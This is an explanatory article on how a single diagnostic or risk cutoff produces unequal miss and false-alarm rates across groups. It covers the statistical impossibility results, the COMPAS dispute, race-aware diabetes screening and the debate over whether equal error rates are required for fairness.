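# Why one diagnostic cutoff gives different error rates in different groups

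## How one cutoff produces different error rates

Most diagnostic tests return a number rather than a plain yes or no. A blood test measures the concentration of a protein, a finger clip estimates how much oxygen the blood carries, and a statistical model uses age, weight and blood pressure to estimate the percentage chance of illness. Someone has to choose the number at which to act, called the cutoff (or a threshold, operating point or decision boundary in some papers). Doctors decide whether to scan, prescribe, admit or send a patient home based on which side of the cutoff the result falls.

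Most diagnostic cutoffs are the same for everyone. But when researchers count errors separately for men and women, or for Black and white patients, they often find that one cutoff misses more disease in one group and raises more false alarms in another. This can happen even if the test doesn't use group membership. The gap is sometimes caused by a faulty instrument, but a sound test can produce one just as large. Doctors, statisticians and the computer scientists who study algorithmic fairness (whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly) still disagree about whether to try to close the gap when the test is sound. Simple arithmetic explains much of their disagreement.

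### An invented blood test

Suppose a blood test gives each patient a score, and higher scores suggest disease. Healthy people average 0 and sick people average 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of people score within one point of their group's average. The laboratory sets the cutoff at 1, halfway between the averages, and counts everyone above it as positive.

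The two curves overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable. The test misses any sick person who scores below 1, which is one standard deviation below the sick average. In a bell curve, 15.9% of values lie at least that far below the average, so the miss rate, or false negative rate, is 15.9%. Medical papers more often report its complement, the sensitivity, which is 84.1% here. Similarly, 15.9% of well people score above 1, because 1 is one standard deviation above the well average. This is the false alarm rate, or false positive rate, and its complement is the specificity. The miss rate is a share of sick people and the false alarm rate is a share of well people, so neither depends on how many people are sick.

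Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 1.5, the test wrongly flags only 6.7% of healthy people but misses 30.9% of sick people. At 0.5, it wrongly flags 30.9% and misses 6.7%. The best cutoff depends on which error does more harm. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes a study of 2,162 men in which a very low cutoff on a prostate cancer marker caught 98% of the men with the disease but correctly cleared only 16% of those without it.

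Another measure, the AUC or "area under the curve", doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person scores higher than a randomly chosen well person. The curve is the ROC curve, which plots the share of sick people caught against the share of well people flagged at every possible cutoff. An AUC of 0.5 means the test ranks people no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every sick person scores higher than every well person. In the example, the sick person's score minus the well person's score averages 2, with a standard deviation of about 1.41 (the square root of 2). This difference is above zero 92% of the time, so the AUC is 0.92.

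The remaining measures also depend on the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of a group that has the disease. For example, if 300 people in a group of 1,000 are sick, the base rate is 30%.

| | Test negative | Test positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 589 | 111 | 700 |
| Sick | 48 | 252 | 300 |

Of the 363 people with a positive result, 252 have the disease, so the positive predictive value is 69%. The test classifies 841 of the 1,000 people correctly (589 without the disease and 252 with it), so its accuracy is 84%. All of these figures depend on knowing who is actually sick. If illness is measured poorly, as in a hospital programme whose designers predicted patients' costs instead, the error rates will be inaccurate too.

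### Only the disease rate differs

A second group differs from the first only in that 5% of its members are sick. Its sick members still score around 2 and its well members around 0. Both error rates stay at 15.9%, because neither depends on the proportion of people who are sick.

The positive predictive value is much lower in the 5% group than in the 30% group. Among 1,000 people in the 5% group, 50 are sick and 950 are well. The test catches 42 of the sick and wrongly flags 151 of the well, so only 42 of the 193 positives, or 22%, are real. A positive result therefore probably means disease for a patient in the 30% group but is probably a false alarm for a patient in the 5% group.

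Accuracy generally depends on the base rate. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* defines it as sensitivity times the base rate, plus specificity times one minus the base rate. At a cutoff of 1, accuracy is 84% in both groups, but only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal there, so the base rate drops out. At a cutoff of 1.5 they differ, and accuracy is 86% in the 30% group and 92% in the 5% group, though the two groups still have identical error rates. Accuracy is higher in the 5% group because it has a larger share of well people, and at this cutoff the test does better on well people.

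The mix of errors changes too. Per 1,000 people at the higher cutoff, the 30% group has about 93 misses and 47 false alarms, and the 5% group has about 15 misses and 63 false alarms. For this reason, *Beyond accuracy*, from October 2026, proposes that test makers report both how often a test errs and in which direction. It shows that both numbers change with prevalence while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. An accuracy gap between groups is weak evidence that a test works worse for anyone.

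*Foundational Statistical Principles* advises doctors to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes, even when the base rate changes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* adds the caveat that this stability depends on an assumption that only disease status affects the test result. The invented example makes that assumption, but it may not hold in real populations. For instance, where a disease is common, people with it may also have had it longer and score higher, in which case the miss rate would differ along with the base rate.

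A risk score is calibrated if, in every group, 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the disease, and likewise for every other percentage. A blood level is not a percentage, but it can be converted to a risk. In the same two groups, a sick person and a well person are equally likely to have a level of exactly 1, so a patient with that level has the group's overall risk, which is 30% in one group and 5% in the other. A level of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely in a sick person, which raises the risk to 76% and 28%. So no single conversion from blood level to risk can be right for both groups. Benger and Ligett prove more generally that if the data do not fully reveal who belongs to which group, it may be impossible to build a score that corresponds to the same risk in each.

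A model that accounts for the difference, giving one patient a 76% risk and the other 28%, is calibrated. But a doctor who then treats everybody above a 30% risk is in effect using a blood-level cutoff of 1 in one group and about 2.05 in the other, so the miss rates differ even though every risk estimate is right. This happens in diabetes screening.

### One group's readings run low

If both groups again have a base rate of 30%, but every score in one group reads 0.5 too low, that group's sick members average 1.5 and its well members average −0.5. With the cutoff still at 1, the group's miss rate rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, and its false alarm rate falls from 15.9% to 6.7%.

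The AUC within each group does not change, because subtracting the same amount from everyone in a group preserves their order. A researcher who checks the ranking separately in each group therefore finds an AUC of 0.92 both times and may conclude that the test works equally well for both. The problem appears only when people from different groups are compared. A sick person from the low-reading group scores higher than a well person from the other group 86% of the time, while a sick person from the other group scores higher than a well person from the low-reading group 96% of the time.

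Accuracy is misleading here. Per 1,000 people in the low-reading group, misses rise from 48 to 93 while false alarms fall from 111 to 47. Total errors therefore fall, and accuracy rises from 84% to 86%. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement even though it was missing nearly twice as many patients.

Checking calibration does reveal this problem. With equal base rates, a reading of 1 should mean a 30% risk in both groups, but it means a 54% risk in the low-reading group. Adding 0.5 to every reading in that group, or giving the group its own cutoff of 0.5, returns both error rates to 15.9%.

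The error rates alone can't explain why the scores are lower. The same rates can come from a biased sensor, as can happen with pulse oximeters, or from a group whose members, both sick and well, naturally have less of the protein. The first case calls for a better instrument and the second perhaps for a different cutoff. Only an independent measurement of the true level can distinguish them.

### One group's readings are noisier

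In the last variation, the well still average 0 and the sick 2, but scores in one group vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The cutoff of 1 is then only two thirds of a standard deviation from each average, so both error rates rise to about 25% and the AUC falls to 0.83.

Changing the cutoff cannot bring both error rates in the noisy group back down at once. Lowering it to 0.5 returns the miss rate to 15.9% but raises the false alarm rate to 37%, and raising it to 1.5 swaps the two figures. Moving the cutoff only moves the group along its own ROC curve, which lies below the other group's curve everywhere except at the two ends. A high score is also weaker evidence in the noisy group, where a score of 2 means a 51% risk at a base rate of 30%, compared with 76% in the ordinary group. Restoring the information missing from the score takes a better measurement or a better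 model.

Real groups tend to differ in several of these ways at once. A higher miss rate in one group can come from low readings, from noise, or from applying the cutoff to a risk that is truly lower there. The false alarm rate and the AUC help narrow down the cause. If the group has more misses and fewer false alarms but about the same AUC, its scores have shifted relative to the cutoff. If it has more of both errors and a lower AUC, the score is worse at separating people with the condition from people without it in that group.

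### Why the rates cannot all match

When base rates differ between groups, even a carefully designed test cannot have the same miss rate, false alarm rate and positive predictive value in every group. Chouldechova (2017) showed this with one line of algebra in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

The line follows from the two-by-two table. Write p for the base rate, N for the number of people in the group, FNR for the miss rate, FPR for the false alarm rate and PPV for the positive predictive value. There are pN sick people, and the test catches all but the missed share of them, so the number of true positives is pN × (1 − FNR). Among the positives, a fraction PPV are true and a fraction 1 − PPV are false, which makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the number of well people, (1 − p)N, gives the false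 alarm rate. N cancels:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any yes-or-no rule applied to any group, as long as some of the positive results are true positives. It doesn't depend on the scores following a bell curve or on how they were produced.

The blood test with two base rates provides a check. In the 30% group the three factors are 0.429, 0.440 and 0.841, and their product is 0.159. In the 5% group they are 0.0526, 3.58 and 0.841, with the same product. The first factor is about one-eighth as large in the 5% group, while the second is about eight times as large. The fall in positive predictive value from 69% to 22% kept the error rates equal.

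If the second factor is held fixed instead, so that both groups have a positive predictive value of 69% and a miss rate of 15.9%, then by the identity the false alarm rate must be 15.9% in the 30% group and 1.9% in the 5% group. No cutoff on the blood test gives the 5% group both a 15.9% miss rate and a 1.9% false alarm rate. The laboratory can raise that group's cutoff to about 2.4, which brings its positive predictive value up to 69%, so that a positive result means the same thing in both groups. The false alarm rate in the 5% group is then 0.8%, but the test misses 66% of the sick people in that group.

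The one exception is a test that raises no false alarms. Its positive predictive value is 100%, so the middle factor is zero and the base rates no longer matter. Such a test may still miss sick people, at the same rate in both groups, but a negative result would then be less reassuring in the group with more disease. Only a perfect test, which makes no errors of either kind, would also make negative results equally reliable in both groups.

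*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers what happens if the disease becomes more or less common in the groups over time. Because positive predictive value depends on prevalence, cutoffs that equalise it today will generally stop doing so, even if the test itself doesn't change. Equal error rates will stay equal, provided that sick and well people in each group keep the same distributions of scores.

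Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The dispute over the score began in May 2016, when ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled higher risk, against 23.5% of white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold the score, denied that it was biased. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, found that a given risk category meant nearly the same rearrest rate for both races (75% for Black defendants and 73% for white defendants in the high category). Both sides' calculations were correct, and both results could hold because the overall rearrest rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

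The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* satisfy the identity to the decimal. To lower the false alarm rate for Black defendants to 23.5%, the rate for white defendants, while a higher-risk label kept its 63% predictive value, the score would have had to miss 62% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, up from 28%. It missed 48% of the white defendants who reoffended, so equalizing the false alarm rates would have reversed the gap in miss rates.

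### Calibrated scores and equal averages

The same controversy motivated a related result about risk scores rather than yes-or-no calls. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, include medical testing among the settings they consider. They require a score to be calibrated within each group, to give sick people the same average score in every group, and to do the same for well people. They prove that no score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

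Their proof is short. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of sick people in it, because 100 people with a 10% risk must include 10 who are sick. Let x be the average score of the well and y the average score of the sick. Then for a group with base rate p,

(1 − p)x + py = p

If the base rate is 30%, the equation is 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3, where x is the average risk among well people and y is the average among sick people. If the base rate is 5%, it is 0.95x + 0.05y = 0.05. If well people average a risk of 2% in both groups, sick people must average about 95% in the 30% group and 62% in the 5% group. The two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, so both averages can match across the groups only if every well person has a risk of zero and every sick person a risk of 100%.

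The same limit applies whether physicians or software assign the scores. Accepting approximate fairness does not help much either, since a second theorem in the paper shows that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up.

A calibrated score can have equal error rates in two groups even when the disease is more common in one of them. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) gives an example. The first group has 40 sick and 10 well people, and the second has 10 sick and 40 well. A test catches every sick person in both groups and wrongly flags 2 of the 10 well people in the first and 8 of the 40 in the second, so each group has a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 20%. Suppose every flagged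 person is then assigned a risk equal to the positive predictive value in their own group, which is 40/42 in the first and 10/18 in the second, and everyone else is assigned a risk of zero. These risks are calibrated, and any cutoff between zero and 10/18 gives the same equal error rates. They don't meet the condition on averages, however, because the average risk among sick people is 95% in the first group and 56% in the second.

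The theorem concerns average scores, not error rates or positive predictive value at a particular cutoff. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values, because the flagged people in one group may score just above the cutoff and those in another far above it. With a cutoff at 10% risk, if everyone flagged in one group has a 12% risk and everyone flagged in another has a 40% risk, the positive predictive values are 12% and 40%, even with perfect calibration in both groups. Making the predictive values equal takes a further step. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives one, and shows that if the risks it starts from are slightly off, the resulting gap in predictive value is at most twice the largest error.

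Later work has ruled out some of the remaining ways around the problem. One popular idea is to remove every trace of group membership from the data before building a model. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that if base rates differ and the data carry no information about group, whether overall, among the sick, or among the well, then they carry no information about the disease either.

The counterexample with 100 patients works because the test was built to have the same two error rates in both groups. As the 2022 essay acknowledges, a calibrated score can have equal error rates only where the groups' ROC curves meet, and there is seldom a reason to expect them to meet at a useful point. The curve for the group with noisy scores does not meet the other group's curve at any useful point. The laboratory could still equalize the error rates by making the test worse for the group with clean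 scores. If it reversed about one in seven of that group's results at random, both groups would have miss rates and false alarm rates of 25%.

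## Diabetes screening: a correct risk score, unequal errors

Suppose every patient at a clinic has either a 5% or a 50% chance of having a disease, and the clinic's risk score gives each patient the right figure. The doctors treat anyone whose score is above 7.5%, so they treat all of the 50% patients and none of the 5% patients. The clinic serves two groups of 1,000 people each. The 50% patients make up half of the first group and one-fifth of the second.

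| | Half high-risk | One-fifth high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 275 | 140 |
| Sick but untreated | 25 | 40 |
| Miss rate | 9% | 29% |
| Well | 725 | 860 |
| Well but treated | 250 | 100 |
| False alarm rate | 34% | 12% |

The doctors miss sick people in the second group about three times as often as in the first, even though every estimate is right and the cutoff is the same. In both groups, a positive result means a 50% risk and a negative result means a 5% risk. The doctors treat every sick patient who scores 50% and miss every sick patient who scores 5%. They miss sick people more often in the second group because a larger share of its sick patients score 5%.

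The disease rates here are 27.5% and 14%, so the impossibility results already predict unequal errors. But equal disease rates would not guarantee equal errors. Suppose every patient in a third group has a 27.5% risk. The disease is as common there as in the first group, but everyone is above the cutoff, so the doctors miss no cases and treat every healthy person. Error rates depend on how risk is spread within a group, not only on the group's average risk.

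The clinic could make the miss rates equal. To raise the first group's rate to 29%, the doctors would have to refuse treatment to about 107 of the 500 patients who have a 50% chance of being sick. To lower the second group's rate to 9%, they would have to treat about 545 of the 800 patients whose risk is only 5%.

### Costs, benefits and the cutoff

Whether those changes would hurt anyone depends on where the cutoff came from. Suppose a test costs c, counting money, time and discomfort, and early detection is worth b to a patient who has the disease. A patient with risk r can expect to gain r × b from the test and pays c either way, so the test is worth having when

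r > c / b

If early detection is worth 50 times the cost of the test, the best cutoff is 2%. The invented clinic's 7.5% cutoff implies a benefit of about 13 times the cost. Moving a group's cutoff away from the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b means either withholding the test from patients who would gain from it on average or giving it to patients who would lose on average.

Type 2 diabetes affects roughly one in ten Americans and can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes, but patients who learn of it early can take drugs and change their diet. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, set the benefit of detection at 70 times the cost of screening. Screening is then worthwhile above a risk of 1.4%, close to the 1.5% cutoff that Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues (2022), in *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United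 States*, drew from national guidelines. At the 70-to-1 ratio, screening a patient with a 3% risk has an expected net benefit of 1.1 times the cost of a test, while screening a patient with a 1% risk has an expected net loss of 0.3 times that cost. Patients above the cutoff are only offered a blood test, so a false alarm means some lost time and a needle prick for a person without diabetes, while a miss can leave diabetes untreated.

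The formula does not include group membership. If c and b are the same for all patients and there are enough tests for all of them, one cutoff gives each patient the best decision and produces the most good overall.

### Asian and White Americans at a 1.5% cutoff

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues applied this cutoff to about 15,000 American adults in a national health survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. They estimated each person's risk of diabetes from age, race and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. In the survey, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans had diabetes.

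At a cutoff of 1.5%, a doctor would screen 81% of the Asian Americans and 69% of the White Americans. The false alarm rates would be 79% and 67%. Everyone above the cutoff in both groups has a risk high enough to justify the test, so the higher false alarm rate among Asian Americans does not show that the policy burdens them with unnecessary tests.

The cutoff is so low that it misses few cases in either group. Of every 1,000 Asian Americans, 190 have an estimated risk below 1.5%. If the estimates are right, fewer than 3 of those 190 have diabetes, compared with 110 of the full 1,000. By the same calculation, the cutoff misses fewer than 5 of the 90 cases per 1,000 White Americans.

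Corbett-Davies and colleagues also calculated that cutoffs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans would screen 75% of each group. An Asian American with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, while a White American with a 1.2% risk would get one that was not worthwhile. Equalizing the false alarm rates would have much the same effect, because so few people have diabetes that each group's false alarm rate is close to the share of the group screened.

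### Infra-marginality

Economists encountered this problem earlier, when they looked for discrimination in human decisions such as lending. A lender who holds two groups to the same standard may still see different default rates among the loans it approves, because the approved borrowers in one group may be far safer than the standard requires. Detecting a double standard requires comparing how the lender treats borrowers at the margin, those who only just qualify or only just fail. Approval and default rates mostly reflect borrowers far from the margin, so they can differ between groups that face the same standard. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

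Miss rates and false alarm rates are averages of this kind. The false alarm rate counts a person without diabetes whose risk was 40% the same as one whose risk was 1.6%. Near the cutoff, the survey policy treats Asian and White Americans alike, since in either group a person with a 1.6% risk gets a test and a person with a 1.4% risk does not.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the best cutoff lies strictly between 0 and 1, then for almost every set of smooth group risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each patient gives the groups equal screening rates or equal false alarm rates. "Almost every" means that distributions drawn at random would have zero probability of producing equal rates, because almost any slight change to one group's distribution breaks the equality. Unlike Chouldechova's identity, the theorem doesn't require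 the groups to have different disease rates.

The theorem concerns only exact equality, though, so a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point satisfies it, and no regulator would care about a gap that small. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate requirements, but the size of the gap depends on the data. In the survey it was 12 percentage points.

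### How uncertainty pulls scores toward the group average

The direction of the gap is partly predictable. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) analyzes lenders who estimate each applicant's ability to repay, and the same mathematics applies to doctors who estimate illness. The lender sees financial data but not group membership, and the data account for the difference between the group averages. The resulting score is correct in the sense that matters to the lender, because applicants with the same score have the same average ability to repay in both groups.

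Reich then reverses the question and asks what score an applicant with a given true ability can expect. If scores and prediction errors follow bell curves, the answer for an applicant with ability a in a group with average μ is

expected score = (1 − γ) × μ + γ × a

where γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. A perfect score has a γ of 1, and the group average drops out. A useless score has a γ of 0, so every applicant simply gets the group average.

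In Reich's illustration, one group averages 0, the other averages −1, and γ is 0.5 in both. An applicant whose true ability is 1 can expect a score of 0.5 in the first group and 0 in the second. With a single cutoff, the lender will turn away a larger share of good borrowers in the lower group and approve a smaller share of bad ones, because all scores in that group shrink toward its lower average. In medicine, the group with less disease tends to have a higher miss rate and a lower false alarm rate than the group with more disease. The false alarm rates in the diabetes survey fit this pattern.

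A separate theorem, which does not assume bell curves, applies whenever prediction is imperfect and the base rates differ. The group with the lower base rate can then match the other group's sensitivity only if it accounts for a larger share of the positive results than of the sick people, or if its results are more informative (a higher negative predictive value and a positive predictive value at least as high), or both. In the invented clinic, the second group meets neither condition. It accounts for 34% of the sick people but only 29% of the positive results, and both predictive values are the same in the two groups.

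Reich's preferred remedy is to collect better data on the group with the lower average, which she calls "affirmative information." In her illustration, raising γ to 0.8 for that group lifts the expected score of the applicant with ability 1 from 0 to 0.6 and closes most of the gap in approval rates among good borrowers. She also tested the idea on US census survey data, predicting from assets, debt and income whether households would pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. Less-educated people who paid were less likely to be approved at every cutoff, although the model didn't use education. Adding many more variables for that group raised their approval rate at many cutoffs, and a larger share of the loans was repaid than when the cutoff was lowered for them.

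Better data cost money, and Reich notes that they can fail as a remedy when the cutoff is far below the average risk. In diabetes screening, the cutoff is 1.5% and the average risk is 9% or more. If doctors knew nothing about individual patients, they would assign everyone the group average and test everyone, so they would miss no one with diabetes. Better information moves some people below the cutoff, including a few who have diabetes, so the miss rate may rise. Its main benefit here is sparing people without diabetes unnecessary tests.

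### Leaving race out of the score

Many doctors object to scores that include race, like the one used in the survey analysis so far. Race-specific estimates may stigmatize patients, weaken their trust in medicine or encourage the belief that races differ by nature. Several hospitals have stopped adjusting estimates of kidney function for race, partly for these reasons.

Coots and colleagues compared diabetes risk scores with and without race, using survey data on about 18,000 adults. The race-blind score used age and BMI. Among people it gave a 1% risk, about 1% had diabetes overall, but about 2% of the Asian Americans did. Among White Americans it gave a 2% risk, just under 1.5% had diabetes. The score also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients. The errors persisted when the researchers added family history, waist circumference, income, insurance and several other factors.

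According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a 1.5% cutoff on a race-blind score acts as a cutoff of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. Asian patients must therefore have about three times the diabetes risk of White patients to reach the cutoff.

Removing race from the risk score complicates the use of error rates to check for fairness. Coots and colleagues found that 84% of Asian Americans and 93% of White Americans would get the same recommendation from the race-aware and race-blind scores. Among the rest, nearly all Asian Americans should lose a screening recommendation under the race-blind score, and nearly all White Americans should gain one. Subtracting 16 points from the race-aware screening rate of 81% for Asian Americans and adding 7 points to the 69% rate for White Americans gives race-blind rates of roughly 65% and 76%. These are approximations because the two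 analyses used slightly different samples. The false alarm gap would reverse, and Asian Americans would appear to get fewer unnecessary tests. A score that adjusted only partly for race could make the false alarm rates equal while still underestimating the risk of Asian patients.

Even so, the race-blind score's errors do less harm than they might seem to. Coots and colleagues valued a screening test at $100 and calculated the average gain per person from switching to the race-aware score. The gain was about $1.50 over the whole population, nearly $8 for Asian Americans, $1.60 for White Americans, and about 5 cents for Hispanic and Black Americans. Most people are far enough from the cutoff to get the same recommendation either way. Those whose recommendation changes are close to the cutoff, where costs and benefits balance, so they gain or lose little from a test.

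Coots and colleagues conclude that if there are important reasons to avoid using race, the clinical gains from using it may not outweigh them. *Designing equitable algorithms*, a later overview of the same line of research, puts more weight on the loss from leaving race out, which it describes as poorer treatment for patients in every group. Both views are consistent with the figures. The average loss is close to zero for Black and Hispanic patients and about five times the national average for Asian Americans, so the disagreement is mostly about Asian Americans.

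### Screening by age and body mass index

American guidelines use age and BMI directly instead of a calculated risk. In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel, recommended that doctors screen adults aged 35 to 70 with a BMI of 25 or more. The panel's grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover without a copay. As with the blood level in the invented test, the same BMI can mean different risks in different groups.

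Aggarwal and colleagues used survey data on 19,335 adults to compare diabetes rates among 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, the lowest age and BMI that qualify for screening. They estimated that 1.4% of White Americans at that age and BMI had diabetes, compared with 3.0% of Hispanic, 3.5% of Black and 3.8% of Asian Americans. At age 35, the other groups reached the White rate at a BMI of 20 for Asian Americans, 18.5 for Hispanic Americans and below 18.5, the bottom of the range studied, for Black Americans. These estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for each group runs from below 18.5 to 23 or 24. The medical news site MDedge reported that if the BMI cutoff stays at 25, the equivalent starting ages are 23 for Asian, 21 for Black and 25 for Hispanic Americans.

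An older version of the rule, which began at age 40 and used the same BMI cutoff for everyone, would have missed a larger share of Black and Hispanic patients than of White patients. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening Criteria* followed patients of community health centers, some of whom developed diabetes or its milder form, prediabetes. The criteria would have selected 54.5% of the White patients who developed either condition, 50.3% of the Black patients and 37.7% of the Hispanic patients. More of the Black and Hispanic patients had developed one of them at a normal weight or before the age of 40.

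These misses are the opposite of Reich's pattern. Black and Hispanic patients had higher odds of the disease than White patients, so a correct score with a single cutoff should tend to miss a smaller share of their cases, but the criteria missed a larger share. This suggests that the criteria understate risk in those groups. It is not proof, because real risk distributions are not bell curves, but it is a reason to check calibration.

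USPSTF's 2021 recommendation partly addresses the problem by asking doctors to consider screening earlier in groups with high rates of diabetes, and at a lower BMI in Asian Americans (it suggests 23). The panel attributes the higher rates largely to social conditions such as the food people can get, though it also notes that differences in body fat may make BMI understate the risk of Asian patients. The American Diabetes Association goes further. *Clinical performance and health equity implications of the American Diabetes Association's 2023 screening recommendation* describes the association's criteria, which make everyone eligible from age 35. Younger adults qualify if they are overweight, defined as a BMI of 23 for Asian Americans and 25 for others, and have another risk factor, which can be minority race or ethnicity. USPSTF took up no recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026,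 and AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) does not mention diabetes among the subjects of the November meeting.

A cutoff set for a broad group ignores differences within that group. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* compared about 90,000 Chinese, Filipino and South Asian adults with 283,110 White adults in one California health plan. Diabetes was more common in the Asian adults at every weight, and among them it was most common in Filipino and South Asian people. So a score calibrated for Asian Americans as a whole probably still underestimates risk for some of them and overestimates it for others. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to look within groups.

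### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the best-known case for equal error rates. It proposes that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever group they belong to. A stricter version also requires equal chances among those who would not repay. The medical equivalent is that a sick person's chance of being detected shouldn't depend on their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro also argue that such a rule shifts the burden of poor predictions from the group that is hard to predict to the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve them.

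Other defenders make a more modest claim. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes scores that are equally accurate for each group from scores that produce the same errors in each. In her view, equal accuracy concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the decision-maker does. She proposes comparing the ratio of false alarms to misses in each group. In the invented clinic, it is 10 to 1 in the first group and 2.5 to 1 in the second, so unnecessary treatment makes up a larger share of the first group's errors. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model can be open to moral criticism for performing worse for an already disadvantaged group, whatever happens afterwards.

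The philosopher Robert Long (2021) argues the opposite in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Against False Positive Rate Equality as a Measure of Fairness*, calling equality of false alarm rates morally irrelevant. Infra-marginality supports his view. If another 1,000 people with a 5% risk joined the clinic's first group, its false alarm rate would fall from 34% to 15% and its miss rate would rise from 9% to 23%, even though the doctors would treat each existing patient as before. It is hard to see how adding these people could make the clinic fairer to the healthy people it treats or less fair to the sick people it misses.

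In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) describes a thought experiment in which everyone has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the markings and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. No algorithm could predict better, and this one ignores the rooms. Yet if the mix of coins differs between the rooms, the error rates and most other statistical measures of fairness can differ too. The algorithm is still calibrated within each group. Hedden argues that the algorithm is plainly fair, so the measures it fails cannot be requirements of fairness.

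Defenders of equal error rates can fairly reply that the coin example assumes away the things that worry them. The rooms have no history, and the markings on the coins are complete and correct. A patient's risk score depends on which facts the clinic chose to collect, and those facts may be more revealing for one group than for another. In the clinic's third group, where everybody scored 27.5%, the patients might really be alike, or the clinic might have failed to ask the questions that would tell them apart. The score is calibrated in both cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who oppose equal error rates, make the same point about calibration in an earlier version (2018) of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. A bank could score applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, and use the calibrated result to refuse creditworthy minority applicants. A false alarm rate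 of 100% would at least prompt someone to ask what information was missing.

But a gap can warrant investigation without having to be closed. The incentive that Hardt, Price and Srebro describe works only if better prediction is the easiest way to comply. A clinic can comply by making worse decisions for the group it serves well, for example by refusing treatment to those 107 patients. Opponents can also ask who would benefit, since in the diabetes survey a higher cutoff for Asian Americans would lower their false alarm rate by not screening people who have a good reason to be tested.

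Opponents and defenders of equalizing error rates disagree about which patients count as alike. Opponents compare patients with the same evidence of illness, whom a single cutoff treats the same. Defenders compare patients who are equally sick, and a single cutoff treats these patients differently. Only the opponents' standard can guide the decision for an individual patient, because doctors don't know who is sick before the test. The defenders' standard is better suited to judging whether the evidence was good enough. The case for forcing the rates to match is weak in diabetes screening, where the risk estimates are calibrated and the gap in error rates comes from a real difference in risk.

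### What a single cutoff takes for granted

The argument for one cutoff depends on accurate records of who has the disease. USPSTF cites figures that 21.4% of Americans with diabetes didn't know or report that they had it. A model trained only on diagnosed cases would count those people as not having diabetes, and if doctors diagnose one group less often, the model would underestimate that group's risk. The national survey includes blood tests, which greatly reduce the problem. The community health center figures are less reliable because they depend on which cases clinics detected. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that forcing error rates to be equal generally can't correct for inaccurate records.

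A shared cutoff also makes sense only if screening is worth the same to everyone. The USPSTF found two randomized trials of screening itself, with about 25,000 participants in total. Neither showed a reduction in deaths over roughly ten years, though that may be too short a period to show one. If early detection were worth half as much as Coots and colleagues assumed, the best cutoff would double to about 2.9%. If it were worth half as much in only one group, the best cutoffs would differ by group.

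There is some evidence that the benefit is similar across groups. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial in people with prediabetes, the effect of diet and exercise did not differ by race and ethnicity. However, the drug metformin reduced new cases by 53% in people with a BMI of 35 or more but by only 3% in those with a BMI between 22 and 30, with wide uncertainty. People who develop diabetes at a low weight might therefore gain less from metformin, which is a reason for caution about very low BMI cutoffs.

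Finally, there must be enough tests for everyone above the cutoff. Coots and colleagues consider a budget that covers only the half of Americans at highest risk. The cutoff would then be about 6%, well above the risk at which a patient starts to benefit, so people near it would lose much more by not being tested. The advantage of the race-aware score for minority patients would grow roughly tenfold.

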